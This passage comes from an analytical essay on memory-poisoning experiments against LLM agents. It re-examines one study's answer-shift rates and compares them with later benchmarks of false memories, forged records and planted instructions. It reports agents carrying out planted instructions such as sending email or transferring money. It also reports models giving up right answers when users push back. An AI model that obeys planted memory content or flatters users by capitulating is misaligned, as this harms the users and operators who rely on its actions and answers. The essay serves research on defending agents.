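The small models would therefore show an answer-shift rate of at least 7% to 17% at a temperature of 0.3 even if no one added anything to their memory. These shifts don't show up in the models' accuracy, which had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points across the ten repeats at that temperature.

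Pinhanez and colleagues limited the models to a few tokens, so almost all the variation came from the choice of letter. An agent that plans before it answers writes more text and has more opportunities to diverge. But MMLU-Redux is fairly hard for small models (the three scored between 49% and 65%), and they would probably be steadier on easier questions.

### Greedy decoding shrinks the problem

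With greedy decoding, an agent that prefers one option by 0.8 to 0.2 should choose it every time, so the expected share of answers that change on a rerun falls from 32% to roughly zero. The remaining changes come from near-ties between options and from longer responses in which an early difference grows.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions at a temperature of zero. GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times on 99.6% of questions about following directions, but on only 50% of college math questions. More accurate models tended to be more consistent, and longer outputs tended to be less consistent. Larger models were not always more consistent. On accounting questions, Llama 3 8B gave the same answer all ten times on 89.0% of questions, while the 70-billion-parameter version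 did so on only 69.5%. These are older models, and Atil and colleagues used them through hosted services. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, the results were the same every time.

Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With greedy decoding and 16-bit numbers, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics exam had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the combinations. The standard deviation was under 2 points for two models that don't write out long reasoning. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on that exam nearly disappeared.

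Researchers who run the model on their own servers can remove more of the noise. The serving program vLLM has an optional mode, still in beta according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, that makes the output independent of batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that an earlier method of this kind made matrix multiplication about 20% slower and that results could still differ between types of GPU. Researchers who use a model through a company's hosted service can't apply these methods themselves because they don't control the servers.

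Greedy decoding also hides some effects of false memories. If a false memory cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.55, the agent still gives the same letter. A perfectly repeatable agent would have a rerun shift rate of zero, but adding any text to its input, even an irrelevant memory, would still alter the scores slightly. That could change the answer when two options were nearly tied.

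### What ordinary variation could explain in the June 2026 experiment

Sakib and Das attribute any change in the agent's answer to the modified memory. This is justified only if the agent would otherwise have repeated its first answer, but they don't report how often it does so when rerun with its memory unchanged. They also don't name the serving software or its settings, which is a common omission. Among 2,257 papers that used locally run models and released no code, Pape and colleagues found that only 36% named the serving program. If Sakib and Das kept the default settings, their backends may have run at different temperatures. For example, Masoudian and colleagues found that Ollama's default was 1.0 for a Gemma model and 0.8 for a Llama model.

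The agent's design adds two more sources of variation. Its planner first decides whether to answer directly or look for evidence, so a different decision can give the backend different text to work from. The agent also updates its memory after each question and may store its own answer there, so a chance difference on an early question could affect later ones. Restoring the memory each time would prevent this, but the experimenters do not mention doing so.

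Some of the 7.80% might be noise. Gemma2-9B and Phi3-14B produced 77 of the 83 changed answers, and small downloadable models are the kind that Pinhanez and colleagues found unstable. Gemma2-9B changed 20 of its 266 answers, or 7.5%, which equals the floor for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a plain rerun at a temperature of 0.3. The comparison is rough because Gemma2-9B answered 88% to 95% of the Open Quiz Commons questions correctly, so it was probably unsure less often and its rerun shift rate was probably lower. But ordinary instability could well explain part of the gap between these backends and the two GPT models.

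Phi3-14B changed its answers most often in cybersecurity (34.48%), where its clean accuracy was also lowest (60.34%). Noise would produce this pattern, because an unsure agent makes more mistakes and changes its answers more often. False memories would also produce it if they work best on an unsure agent, so the pattern doesn't show which of the two caused the changes.

Noise can't have been large for GPT-5.4 mini, since only one of its 266 answers changed for any reason. A false memory could mask noise by pushing an agent toward its usual answers, but under the formulas above, the expected rerun shift rate is never more than twice the expected answer-shift rate. One change in 266 is 0.4%, so the rerun shift rate was probably below 1% and, allowing for luck, is unlikely to have been more than a few percent. This limit applies only to GPT-5.4 mini, which got at least 98% of these questions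 right in every domain, and can't be extended to a model that was often unsure.

There is some evidence that noise alone doesn't explain Phi3-14B's changed answers. Two clean runs are interchangeable, so ordinary variation should move about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. As calculated earlier, at least 13 of Phi3-14B's 19 changed machine-learning answers went from right to wrong, so at most 6 went the other way. Noise alone would produce a split of 13 to 6 or worse about once in 12 tries. That split is the one most consistent with noise, and it requires all six answers that were wrong in the clean run to have become right. Noise would produce a split of 16 to 3 or worse only about once in 450 tries. The false memories probably had an effect, but a single rerun of the clean condition would have given a much better idea of its size.

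### Control runs

The simplest control is to repeat the clean run. This shows how many answers change because of sampling, rounding and the agent's own planning, and so whether ordinary variation can explain the result. Sakib and Das would have had to ask another 1,064 questions. In *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) recommend running fixed inputs about ten times or more to establish a baseline. They also warn that noise can depend on server traffic, so a baseline measured only when traffic is light may be too low. Alternating clean and poisoned runs over the same hours would expose both to similar traffic.

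The next control replaces the false memory with an irrelevant one of equal length, such as a true sentence about the boiling point of water in the Australia example. This helps rule out the extra text itself as the cause of a changed answer. A memory system that searches by similarity will probably not retrieve a sentence about water for a question about Australia, so the experimenter has to make sure the irrelevant memory reaches the model. Otherwise, this control is just another clean run. Sakib and Das filled the clean memory with neutral information, but they do not report whether it matched the false information in length or reached the model as often.

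A true and relevant memory, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", tests whether the falsehood itself matters or whether any stored sentence on the topic can change the agent's answers. A true memory should also correct some wrong answers, which count as shifts, so a fair comparison counts only answers that go from right to wrong. If the true memory doesn't help on questions the agent got wrong, the agent may not be using its memory at all, and a low answer-shift rate under false memories wouldn't show that it resists them.

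Here is how the results might look for 200 questions, with made-up numbers. Each row compares one run with the first clean run.

| Second run | Changed answers | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run repeated | 12 (6%) | 6 |
| Irrelevant memory of equal length | 18 (9%) | 9 |
| True relevant memory | 26 (13%) | 5 |
| False memory | 40 (20%) | 30 |

The excess shift is 14 points when measured against the repeated clean run and 11 points when measured against the irrelevant memory. The second figure is the better estimate of the false statement's effect, because extra text alone seems to account for 3 points. The true memory also changed many answers, but it turned only 5 right answers wrong, while the false memory turned 30 wrong.

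Finally, the experimenter can ask each question several times in every condition. This makes it less likely that chance variation in a single answer will be mistaken for an effect of the memory. It also gives direct estimates of the probabilities *p* and *q*, so the experimenter can see the full 30-point drop in the earlier example as well as the 18-point excess shift, and can detect an effect on questions where the agent was evenly split. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from re-answering is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the noise from re-answering, but on a set of 164 programming problems it cut the smallest statistically significant difference from about 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

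## Answer shifts by model and by domain

Sakib and Das tested each of their four backends on three domains, so the pooled answer-shift rate of 7.80% combines twelve results, which range from 0% to 34.48%. The table gives the number of changed answers for each backend in each domain, with the answer-shift rate in brackets.

| Backend | Cybersecurity (58 questions) | Machine learning (110) | Networking (98) | All three (266) |
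|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 (0.00%) | 1 (0.91%) | 0 (0.00%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 (1.72%) | 1 (0.91%) | 3 (3.06%) | 5 (1.9%) |
| Gemma2-9B | 5 (8.62%) | 5 (4.55%) | 10 (10.20%) | 20 (7.5%) |
| Phi3-14B | 20 (34.48%) | 19 (17.27%) | 18 (18.37%) | 57 (21.4%) |

Sakib and Das print only the twelve percentages, so the counts and the numbers of questions are inferred from them. One changed answer out of 58 is 1.72%, one out of 110 is 0.91%, and three out of 98 is 3.06%. The agent's clean accuracies on the Open Quiz Commons questions fit the same sizes. The study's other question sets don't fit. Their accuracies suggest 128 machine-learning questions and 50 networking questions, but 0.91% of 128 and 3.06% of 50 aren't whole numbers. The inferred counts in the table add up to 83, the number of changed answers behind the pooled rate of 7.80%.

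On the same 266 questions, Phi3-14B changed 57 answers and GPT-5.4 mini changed one. The models rank in the same order in every domain, except that the two GPT models tie in machine learning. This consistency is better evidence of a real difference between models than the result for any one model in a single domain, since several of those results include only a few changed answers.

Sakib and Das's data show, as they observe, an especially pronounced effect for the open-source models, but two open and two closed backends are too few to show that openness matters. The open backends were also less accurate. Age alone can't explain the gap, because GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, like Gemma2-9B and Phi3-14B, and changed only 5 answers.

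### Accuracy before any false memory

Sakib and Das first measured how often the agent answered correctly with a clean memory. Their questions came from Open Quiz Commons, the widely used exam benchmark MMLU, and the study website PrepBharat.

| Questions | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-4o mini | Gemma2-9B | Phi3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Open Quiz Commons | 98.28% | 96.55% | 87.93% | 60.34% |
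| Cybersecurity, MMLU | 85.34% | 85.34% | 77.59% | 64.66% |
| Machine learning, Open Quiz Commons | 99.09% | 98.18% | 95.45% | 94.55% |
| Machine learning, MMLU | 85.16% | 70.31% | 56.25% | 53.91% |
| Networking, Open Quiz Commons | 98.98% | 98.98% | 90.82% | 83.67% |
| Networking, PrepBharat | 94.00% | 92.00% | 80.00% | 80.00% |
| Mean of the six | 93.48% | 90.23% | 81.34% | 72.86% |

The more accurate backends also changed their answers less often. Across the twelve Open Quiz Commons cells, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and answer-shift rate is −0.87, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of how the arrangement of options affects multiple-choice answers, found a similar correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the share of answers that flipped. It also warns that a low flip rate doesn't imply high accuracy, since a model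 that always gives the same wrong answer never flips.

Accuracy alone does not explain how often a model changes its answers. On the machine-learning questions, Gemma2-9B got 105 of 110 right in the clean run and Phi3-14B got 104, but Gemma2-9B then changed 5 answers and Phi3-14B changed 19.

The false-memory test apparently used the easier questions. This matters most for the GPT models, which got at least 96% of these right in every domain, so their low rates were measured on material they know well. GPT-4o mini got only 70.31% of the MMLU machine-learning questions right. If answers shift more often where a model is unsure, its rate there would probably be well above 0.91%. Sakib and Das had the harder questions and the clean accuracies for them, but they report no false-memory results on them.

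The other three backends did much better on the Open Quiz Commons cybersecurity questions than on the MMLU ones, but Phi3-14B did worse (60.34% against 64.66%). It may have lacked the knowledge, or there may have been a formatting problem. For instance, if the program often failed to read the model's chosen letter, that could lower the score and also produce spurious answer shifts. Sakib and Das don't report how many replies were unreadable. This is worth checking before anyone quotes Phi3-14B's 34.48% shift rate on the cybersecurity questions, which is the highest in the study.

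### How many right answers were lost

As calculated earlier, at least 18 of the 83 shifts were harmful, because when a backend changes more answers in a cell than it originally got wrong, some of the changed answers must have been correct. This minimum assumes that the accuracy and shift tables describe the same clean run. If Sakib and Das reran the clean condition for the false-memory test, ordinary variation between runs could change it slightly.

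Phi3-14B's machine-learning answers account for 13 of the minimum of 18 right answers lost. The other five come from networking. Phi3-14B got 16 answers wrong there and changed 18, so it lost at least 2 right answers. GPT-4o mini got 1 wrong and changed 3, so it also lost at least 2. Gemma2-9B got 9 wrong and changed 10, so it lost at least 1. The minimum is zero for the other eight combinations of model and domain.

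One of those eight is Phi3-14B in cybersecurity, which has the highest rate in the study. It got 23 of the 58 questions wrong in the clean run, so all 20 changes could have been on questions it had already missed. In that case, the false memories might have raised its score from 35 to as much as 55. If all 20 changes were from right answers to wrong ones, its score fell to 15. Its accuracy after the false memories could therefore be anywhere from 26% to 95%. The published figures don't rule out the top of that range, though it is very implausible.

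The same bounds can serve for a fairer comparison between backends, based only on the questions each one first answered correctly.

| Backend | Right in the clean run | Changed answers | Right answers lost | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 263 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0% to 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 261 | 5 | 2 to 5 | 0.8% to 1.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 245 | 20 | 1 to 20 | 0.4% to 8.2% |
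| Phi3-14B | 221 | 57 | 15 to 57 | 6.8% to 25.8% |

Phi3-14B lost a larger share of its right answers than either GPT model, even assuming the best case for Phi3-14B and the worst for the GPT models. It probably also lost a larger share than Gemma2-9B, but their ranges overlap slightly, so the bounds alone don't prove it.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, avoided this uncertainty by using 74 questions that both of their models answered correctly when shown no outdated answer. For each question, they gave the model four numbered statements and told it that higher numbers were newer. In the clean condition, one statement contained the current answer and three were unrelated. In the other condition, an outdated answer replaced one of the unrelated statements. Qwen2.5-7B changed 41 of its 74 answers (55.4%) and Qwen3-14B changed 9 (12.2%). All 50 changes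 were harmful, because each time the model switched from the correct answer to the outdated one.

These rates are high partly because the models' training often favored the outdated statements. The benchmark's "current" facts are invented, such as Thomas Kyd having written *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the outdated ones often match the real world (Pierre Beaumarchais wrote it). In Sakib and Das's experiment, by contrast, a false memory would usually have contradicted what the backend had learned, at least on questions it could answer. Poikarayil and colleagues' result is therefore more useful as an example of good reporting than as an estimate of how often a false textbook fact changes an answer.

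### No domain is the most vulnerable for every backend

Answers shifted most often in networking for GPT-4o mini and Gemma2-9B, and in cybersecurity for Phi3-14B. GPT-5.4 mini's only shift was in machine learning, where the other three models' answers shifted least often. Sakib and Das suggest that vulnerability may depend on the domain as well as the model. That is possible, but most of the differences between domains in their data come from one or two answers.

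One more changed answer in cybersecurity would have raised Gemma2-9B's rate there above its networking rate, and the same is true of GPT-4o mini. A sixth changed answer would have put Gemma2-9B at 10.34%, just above its networking rate, and a second would have put GPT-4o mini at 3.45%. Phi3-14B's rates in machine learning and networking are only about a percentage point apart. The only large gap is between those two rates and its 34.48% in cybersecurity, where it changed 20 answers. Changing 10 would have been enough to match its machine learning rate.

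Some backends, but not all, had higher shift rates in domains where their clean accuracy was lower. Phi3-14B shifted most in cybersecurity, where it was least accurate, and least in machine learning, where it was most accurate. GPT-4o mini showed nearly the opposite pattern, with its highest shift rate in networking, where it made only one mistake. It changed only five answers in all, however, so this pattern may be due to chance.

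Each "domain" in this experiment is also just one set of questions and the false statements Sakib and Das stored for it. The cybersecurity statements may have been more plausible than the machine-learning ones, or matched their questions more closely. That would make the rates differ even if models were equally easy to mislead about both subjects. To separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the materials, an experimenter would need several independently written question sets per domain and false statements of similar relevance and strength. Sakib and Das could easily have done a partial check with the second question set they had for each domain.

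### Pushing the agent toward option C

In the two steering experiments, Sakib and Das tried to push the agent toward option C with earlier examples or feedback on its first answer. The feedback confirmed the agent's answer if it was C and otherwise encouraged the agent to reconsider in favor of C. The table gives the steering gains in percentage points.

| Backend | Examples: cybersecurity | Examples: machine learning | Examples: networking | Feedback: cybersecurity | Feedback: machine learning | Feedback: networking |
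|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.00 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.72 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 1.82 | 1.02 | 1.72 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.00 | 0.91 | 2.05 | 8.62 | 4.54 | 11.23 |
| Phi3-14B | 8.62 | 2.73 | 3.06 | 12.07 | 9.09 | 5.10 |

The examples had little effect on three of the four backends. Over all 266 questions, they produced a net gain of 2 C answers for GPT-5.4 mini, 3 each for GPT-4o mini and Gemma2-9B, and 11 for Phi3-14B. Feedback produced gains of 3 for GPT-5.4 mini, 7 for GPT-4o mini, 21 for Gemma2-9B and 22 for Phi3-14B. Feedback steered Gemma2-9B about as much as Phi3-14B, although false memories had changed almost three times as many of Phi3-14B's answers. A model's resistance to one kind of manipulation is a poor guide to its resistance to another, even on what appear to be the same questions.

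Most moves to C were probably mistakes. GPT-5.4 mini, which got almost everything right, chose C on only 38 of the 266 questions, so C was the correct answer to about one question in seven. But some moves may have been corrections. On the cybersecurity questions, GPT-5.4 mini chose C 12 times and made only one mistake, so C was the answer to at least 11 of them. Phi3-14B first chose C only 8 times, so it must have missed at least three of those. Its net gain of five C answers after the examples could include some of the ones it missed. Sakib and Das write that they also report the change in accuracy, which would settle this, but their steering results don't include it.

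In the feedback experiment, the agent reads the feedback along with the question on its second attempt, so the experiment doesn't strictly test memory. It is closer to a user disputing a chatbot's answer, which researchers have studied separately as sycophancy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that when a user pushed back, a small Qwen model and a small Llama model switched from right answers to wrong ones in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, but from wrong answers to right ones in only 12.5% and 14.0%.

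Those rates are far higher than the steering gains, but unlike the gains, they count a switch to any wrong answer and cover only questions the model first answered correctly. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) criticizes the usual flip rate for counting self-correction and giving in as the same event. It found that under pressure, one model worked out the answer again and corrected itself, while another changed its answer without doing so.

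### Tests on newer models

Gemma2-9B and Phi3-14B are two years old, so their rates are weak evidence about agents built on current models. Although the GPT backends have low rates, tests from autumn 2026 don't support the conclusion that the problem has largely gone away.

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to that of Sakib and Das. It tested six models released in 2026, at a temperature of zero, on questions that each offered three actions. One question, for example, was whether to merge two customer-support tickets whose accounts don't match. A false memory counted as successful only if the model chose the appropriate action both without any memory and with a clean memory, and then chose the action the false memory favored. In the terms used here, this is a targeted-shift rate among questions first answered correctly.

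| Model | Errors with clean memory | False rule written directly into memory | Memory formed from partly forged records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 20.4% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.8% | 31.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.9% | 44.7% | 44.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.2% | 64.1% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.3% | 83.0% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.1% | 90.6% | 78.5% |

The models again differ widely, but the differences are no longer linked to accuracy. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna made the fewest errors with a clean memory and followed the directly written false rule most often. Both are closed, so closed models aren't reliably more resistant to false memories either.

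The ranking of the models also depends on how the false memory was created. In the last column, the researchers gave each model a short history of past cases, most of them forged, and let it write its own memory from them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much less vulnerable than GPT-5.6 Luna to a directly written rule but more vulnerable to the forged history.

These results don't establish that current models are ten times easier to mislead than those of Sakib and Das. A model has little basis for rejecting a false rule about merging tickets, since agents rely on memory for such rules, but it can check a false statement about networking against what it learned in training. Pan and colleagues also gave the model the memory with every question, whereas Sakib and Das's agent may have failed to retrieve some of its false statements.

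When Pan and colleagues rebuilt the agent with different software, the rates for directly written rules changed by less than 2 points for every model. Removing the answer options made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 5's rate was 58.0% when it replied in its own words, against 20.4% with multiple choice, and Qwen3.8-Flash's was 82.7% against 44.7%. The two formats didn't use exactly the same questions, but gaps of about 38 points suggest that multiple-choice tests may understate how often a false memory affects an agent in ordinary use.

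Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini, the steadiest backend in the June experiment, in MemoryDojo. The table covers four models, each combined with five memory systems. It shows the share of later tasks in which the agent carried out the planted instruction, such as sending a particular email or transferring money.

| Memory system | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
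|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | 0.28% | 9.31% | 3.10% | 2.12% |
| Mem0 | 1.97% | 21.02% | 16.22% | 6.63% |
| Letta | 4.94% | 46.26% | 35.26% | 15.09% |
| A-MEM | 23.98% | 44.01% | 28.91% | 33.85% |
| Memora | 48.66% | 29.76% | 38.79% | 31.73% |

GPT-5.4 mini carried out the planted instruction in about 2 of 709 later tasks with Graphiti and about 345 with Memora. It had the lowest rate of the four models on four memory systems and the highest on the fifth, so a ranking of models made with one memory system may not hold for another. Yang and colleagues tuned the planted text against GPT-5.6 Luna, which probably raised that model's rates relative to the others. They also changed the model that processes the memories whenever they changed the one that does the tasks, so the differences between columns don't come from the answering model alone.

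GPT-5.4 mini was also much more likely than the others to obey the planted instruction in the task where it first appeared, before memory played any part. It did so in 48% to 72% of runs, depending on the memory system, while the other three models never exceeded 30%. A model that almost never changes a textbook answer because of a false memory can still readily follow a planted instruction. The reasoning setting may matter. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* reports that the model scored 88.0% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, at its highest reasoning setting. Yang and colleagues ran it at its default setting, with no reasoning step, and Sakib and Das don't report which setting they used.

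## Why a false memory moves some models more than others

When an agent reads a false statement before it answers, its backend has two sources to draw on: what the model learned in training and the text in its context window, including any retrieved memories. If training points to Canberra and a stored note says Sydney, the answer depends on which source has more influence. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, call this a context–memory conflict. (Confusingly, "memory" in that phrase means the model's own parameters, not the agent's memory store.)

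### An illustration with log-odds

A model might give the right answer a probability of 0.90 and the wrong answer that a false memory supports a probability of 0.05. We call the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities the model's margin, which here is ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. At a temperature of 1, the margin equals the difference between the two answers' scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. A less certain model, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, has a margin of only 0.51.

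Now suppose that the stored claim adds a weight *w* to the score of the planted option and leaves the other scores alone. The planted option overtakes the right one only if

*w* > ln(*p*_right / *p*_planted)

The table shows what happens to both models when *w* is 1.5.

| | Confident model | Unsure model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, clean run | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Planted answer, clean run | 0.05 | 0.30 |
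| Margin | 2.89 | 0.51 |
| Right answer, poisoned run | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Planted answer, poisoned run | 0.19 | 0.66 |

With greedy decoding, both models answer correctly in the clean run, but only the unsure one changes its answer when given the false memory. These numbers are made up, and no real model adds a fixed weight for every claim, but the example separates two reasons why a model might resist a false memory. It may know the fact well and so have a large margin, or it may give stored text little weight.

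Real models don't always move toward the position a text argues for. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave leading models human-written arguments on controversial issues. One-sided arguments against a TikTok ban made Llama 3.1 8B 12.2% more favorable to the ban. Text can also change an answer without mentioning the claim in question. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) reports that passages on other subjects made all five tested models more willing to accept false claims about wind energy, and that they raised acceptance of false claims by 14.22 percentage points more than acceptance of true ones.

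A false passage can also lead to a wrong answer other than the planted one. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) covers 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading a misleading passage. Of these answers, 59.6% repeated the planted one, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct.

### Events before and after a model's training

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) directly tested whether models resist false text better when they know the answer. It used 3,629 questions about dated news events. Of these, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the training cutoff (the date a model's training data ends) of every model tested on them. The other 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs.

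The date of an event is only a rough guide to what a model knows. For example, one question from April 2026 asks about an office that a politician held from 2018 to 2022. Lai and Huang therefore also asked each question without a passage and recorded whether the model got it right. Without a passage, the models correctly answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions about events after the cutoff.

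For every question, a language model wrote three news-style passages of similar length. One supported the right answer, one supported a planted false answer, and one left the question open. The default instructions warned that the passage might be incorrect and asked the tested model to give the answer it believed if the passage contradicted its knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the planted answer after reading the false passage. The last two columns split the earlier events by whether the model had answered correctly without a passage.

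| Model | After the cutoff | Before the cutoff | Before, answer known | Before, answer not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 33.9% | 21.9% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 42.7% | 33.1% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 91.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 80.8% | 70.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.1% | 82.1% | 74.1% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

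All five models tested on both periods adopted the false answer more often for events after their cutoff, and GPT-5.1's rate more than doubled. In the earlier period, every model adopted the false answer less often on questions it could answer unaided. Both results fit the idea that a larger margin makes a model less likely to adopt a false answer.

But knowledge can't explain most of the differences between models. Without a passage, o4-mini could answer 62% of the earlier questions and GPT-4.1 mini could answer 60%, yet their adoption rates were 33.9% and 82.1%. If GPT-4.1 mini had been able to answer as many questions as o4-mini, and its adoption rates on questions it could and couldn't answer had stayed the same, its overall rate would have fallen by only about half a percentage point. Either o4-mini's knowledge was firmer, which a single answer per question can't show, or it gave the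 passages less weight.

FutureBench has some weaknesses. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers. No human checked its judgments, although a second model agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 200. A full news passage may also be more persuasive than the one-line note an agent would typically retrieve.

### Instructions change how much the text counts

Lai and Huang also kept the questions and passages fixed and changed only the instructions. One prompt, called Verify, told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to use it as the primary basis for its answer. On events before the cutoff, Verify raised adoption in all five models, including from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini and from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1. It also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy when the passage was true, from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer.

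After the cutoff, Verify raised adoption only for o4-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's adoption rate fell from 71.6% to 60.9%, but the drop brought little gain in accuracy. In the 247 cases where it stopped giving the planted answer, it refused to answer 243 times and answered correctly only 4 times.

Lai and Huang tried more prompts with o4-mini on the 902 most recent questions.

| Instruction to o4-mini | Planted answers |
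|---|---|
| Prefer the passage, with no checking | 97.3% |
| Verify: check the passage, but use it as the main source | 95.6% |
| Answer from your own knowledge, then compare | 84.1% |
| Default | 82.3% |
| Warning: the passage may be deliberately misleading, and your own knowledge takes precedence | 75.2% |
| Weigh the passage against your own knowledge | 69.0% |

The Verify prompt probably failed because it told the model which source to prefer. A prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check led to slightly more planted answers than Verify did, so the check itself seems to have helped a little.

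The warning lowered o4-mini's rate by only 7 points, which makes sense because the model had no information about most of these events. The same warning worked much better on events before the cutoff, where the models often had a correct answer to return to. There, it restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the right answers that each model had lost under Verify, and it changed accuracy with true passages by less than a point, compared with a 2.5-point drop for o4-mini on the recent events. The prompt to weigh both sources gave o4-mini its best result in the table, but Lai and Huang didn't test it with true passages, so it may also lower accuracy when the passage is correct.

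*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found even larger effects with one false sentence per question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. When the sentence came before the question with no instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave the false answer about 98% or 99% of the time. On a subset of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. GPT-5.5 then gave the false answer 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 11.8%, but Llama 4 Maverick gave it 50.6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

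How well known the fact was also mattered, but mainly when the model had already answered before it was shown the contradicting sentence. In that version, Claude switched to the false answer on 95.3% of the obscure facts and 71.7% of the famous ones, and Llama on 84.6% and 53.8%. When the sentence came before the question, fame made almost no difference for any model except Llama. A model that can recall a fact correctly may still repeat a falsehood if it treats the text as a premise to accept.

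An agent's developer writes the words that introduce retrieved memories to the model. With the same false memory and the same backend, "Here are facts about this topic" could produce a very different answer-shift rate from "Here are old notes that may be wrong." Sakib and Das don't print the wording they used, so readers can't tell whether it made the backends more likely to rely on the memory.

The plausibility of the claim also matters. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge and ignore the passage it was shown. It chose the right answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 71.8% when the passage contradicted this implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. In the June experiment, unequal plausibility may explain the differences between domains, but it is less likely to explain the differences between backends if every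 backend received the same false statements.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) come closest to holding constant what the models know. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, they tested five recent models on multiple-choice questions that all five repeatedly answered correctly without any document. On most of their question sets, the models still chose the false document's answer more often than the right one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own answers most often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash was closer to the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Models that all know a fact can therefore differ greatly in how they treat a document that contradicts it. Only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict, and those were much more likely to keep the right answer.

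### Errors and shifts in the June 2026 experiment

Weak knowledge would explain why, as noted earlier, the backends in Sakib and Das changed more answers where they made more mistakes in the clean run. Across the twelve combinations of backend and domain, the linear correlation between the error rate and the answer-shift rate is about 0.93.

Phi3-14B in cybersecurity, with 40% errors and 34% shifts, is far from the other eleven points and accounts for some of the correlation, which is 0.80 without it. The nine points from the other three backends have a correlation of 0.91, so the pattern doesn't depend entirely on Phi3-14B. But the three points from each backend are not independent, so the twelve points are weaker evidence than twelve independent points would be.

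Phi3-14B in machine learning is the clear exception, with an error rate of 5% and a shift rate of 17%. A straight line fitted to all twelve points would predict about 7 changed answers for it, compared with the 19 observed.

An error rate shows how often a model chose the right option, but not by what margin. Phi3-14B may have answered many machine-learning questions correctly by small margins, like the unsure model in the illustration. It may also have given the stored text more weight than the other backends did, or it may just have been less consistent between runs.

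The published results can't separate weak knowledge from unstable answers, because a small margin causes both. Suppose the two models in the illustration sample their answers, with the remaining probability divided equally between the other two options. The confident model is wrong 10% of the time, and two clean runs disagree on 19% of such questions. The unsure model is wrong 50% of the time, and two clean runs disagree on 64%.

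We should also expect a correlation on statistical grounds, because the error rate and the shift rate are both calculated from the same clean-run answers. Suppose that in the clean run an agent gets a question wrong that it usually gets right. That answer counts as an error, and if the agent returns to its usual answer in the poisoned run, the change also counts as a shift.

A second clean run would have helped with both problems, since Sakib and Das could also have measured errors in one clean run and shifts against the other. If the correlation had remained, it would have been good evidence that false memories are more effective where a model's knowledge is weak. FutureBench is better evidence for this, because Lai and Huang ran the models at a temperature of zero and counted only the planted answer.

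### Do larger and more capable models resist better?

In the June experiment, Phi3-14B changed almost three times as many answers as the smaller Gemma2-9B. This gives some reason to doubt that larger models resist false memories better, even if they know more.

Early studies disagreed on this question. *CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve models, from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, on questions each model could already answer. It gave each model one passage that supported its answer and another that contradicted it. Within each series of models, the larger ones kept their own answer less often. From the smallest to the largest Llama 2 model, the rate fell by about 11 percentage points when the passages were in random order, and from 56.44% to 38.97% when the contradicting passage came last.

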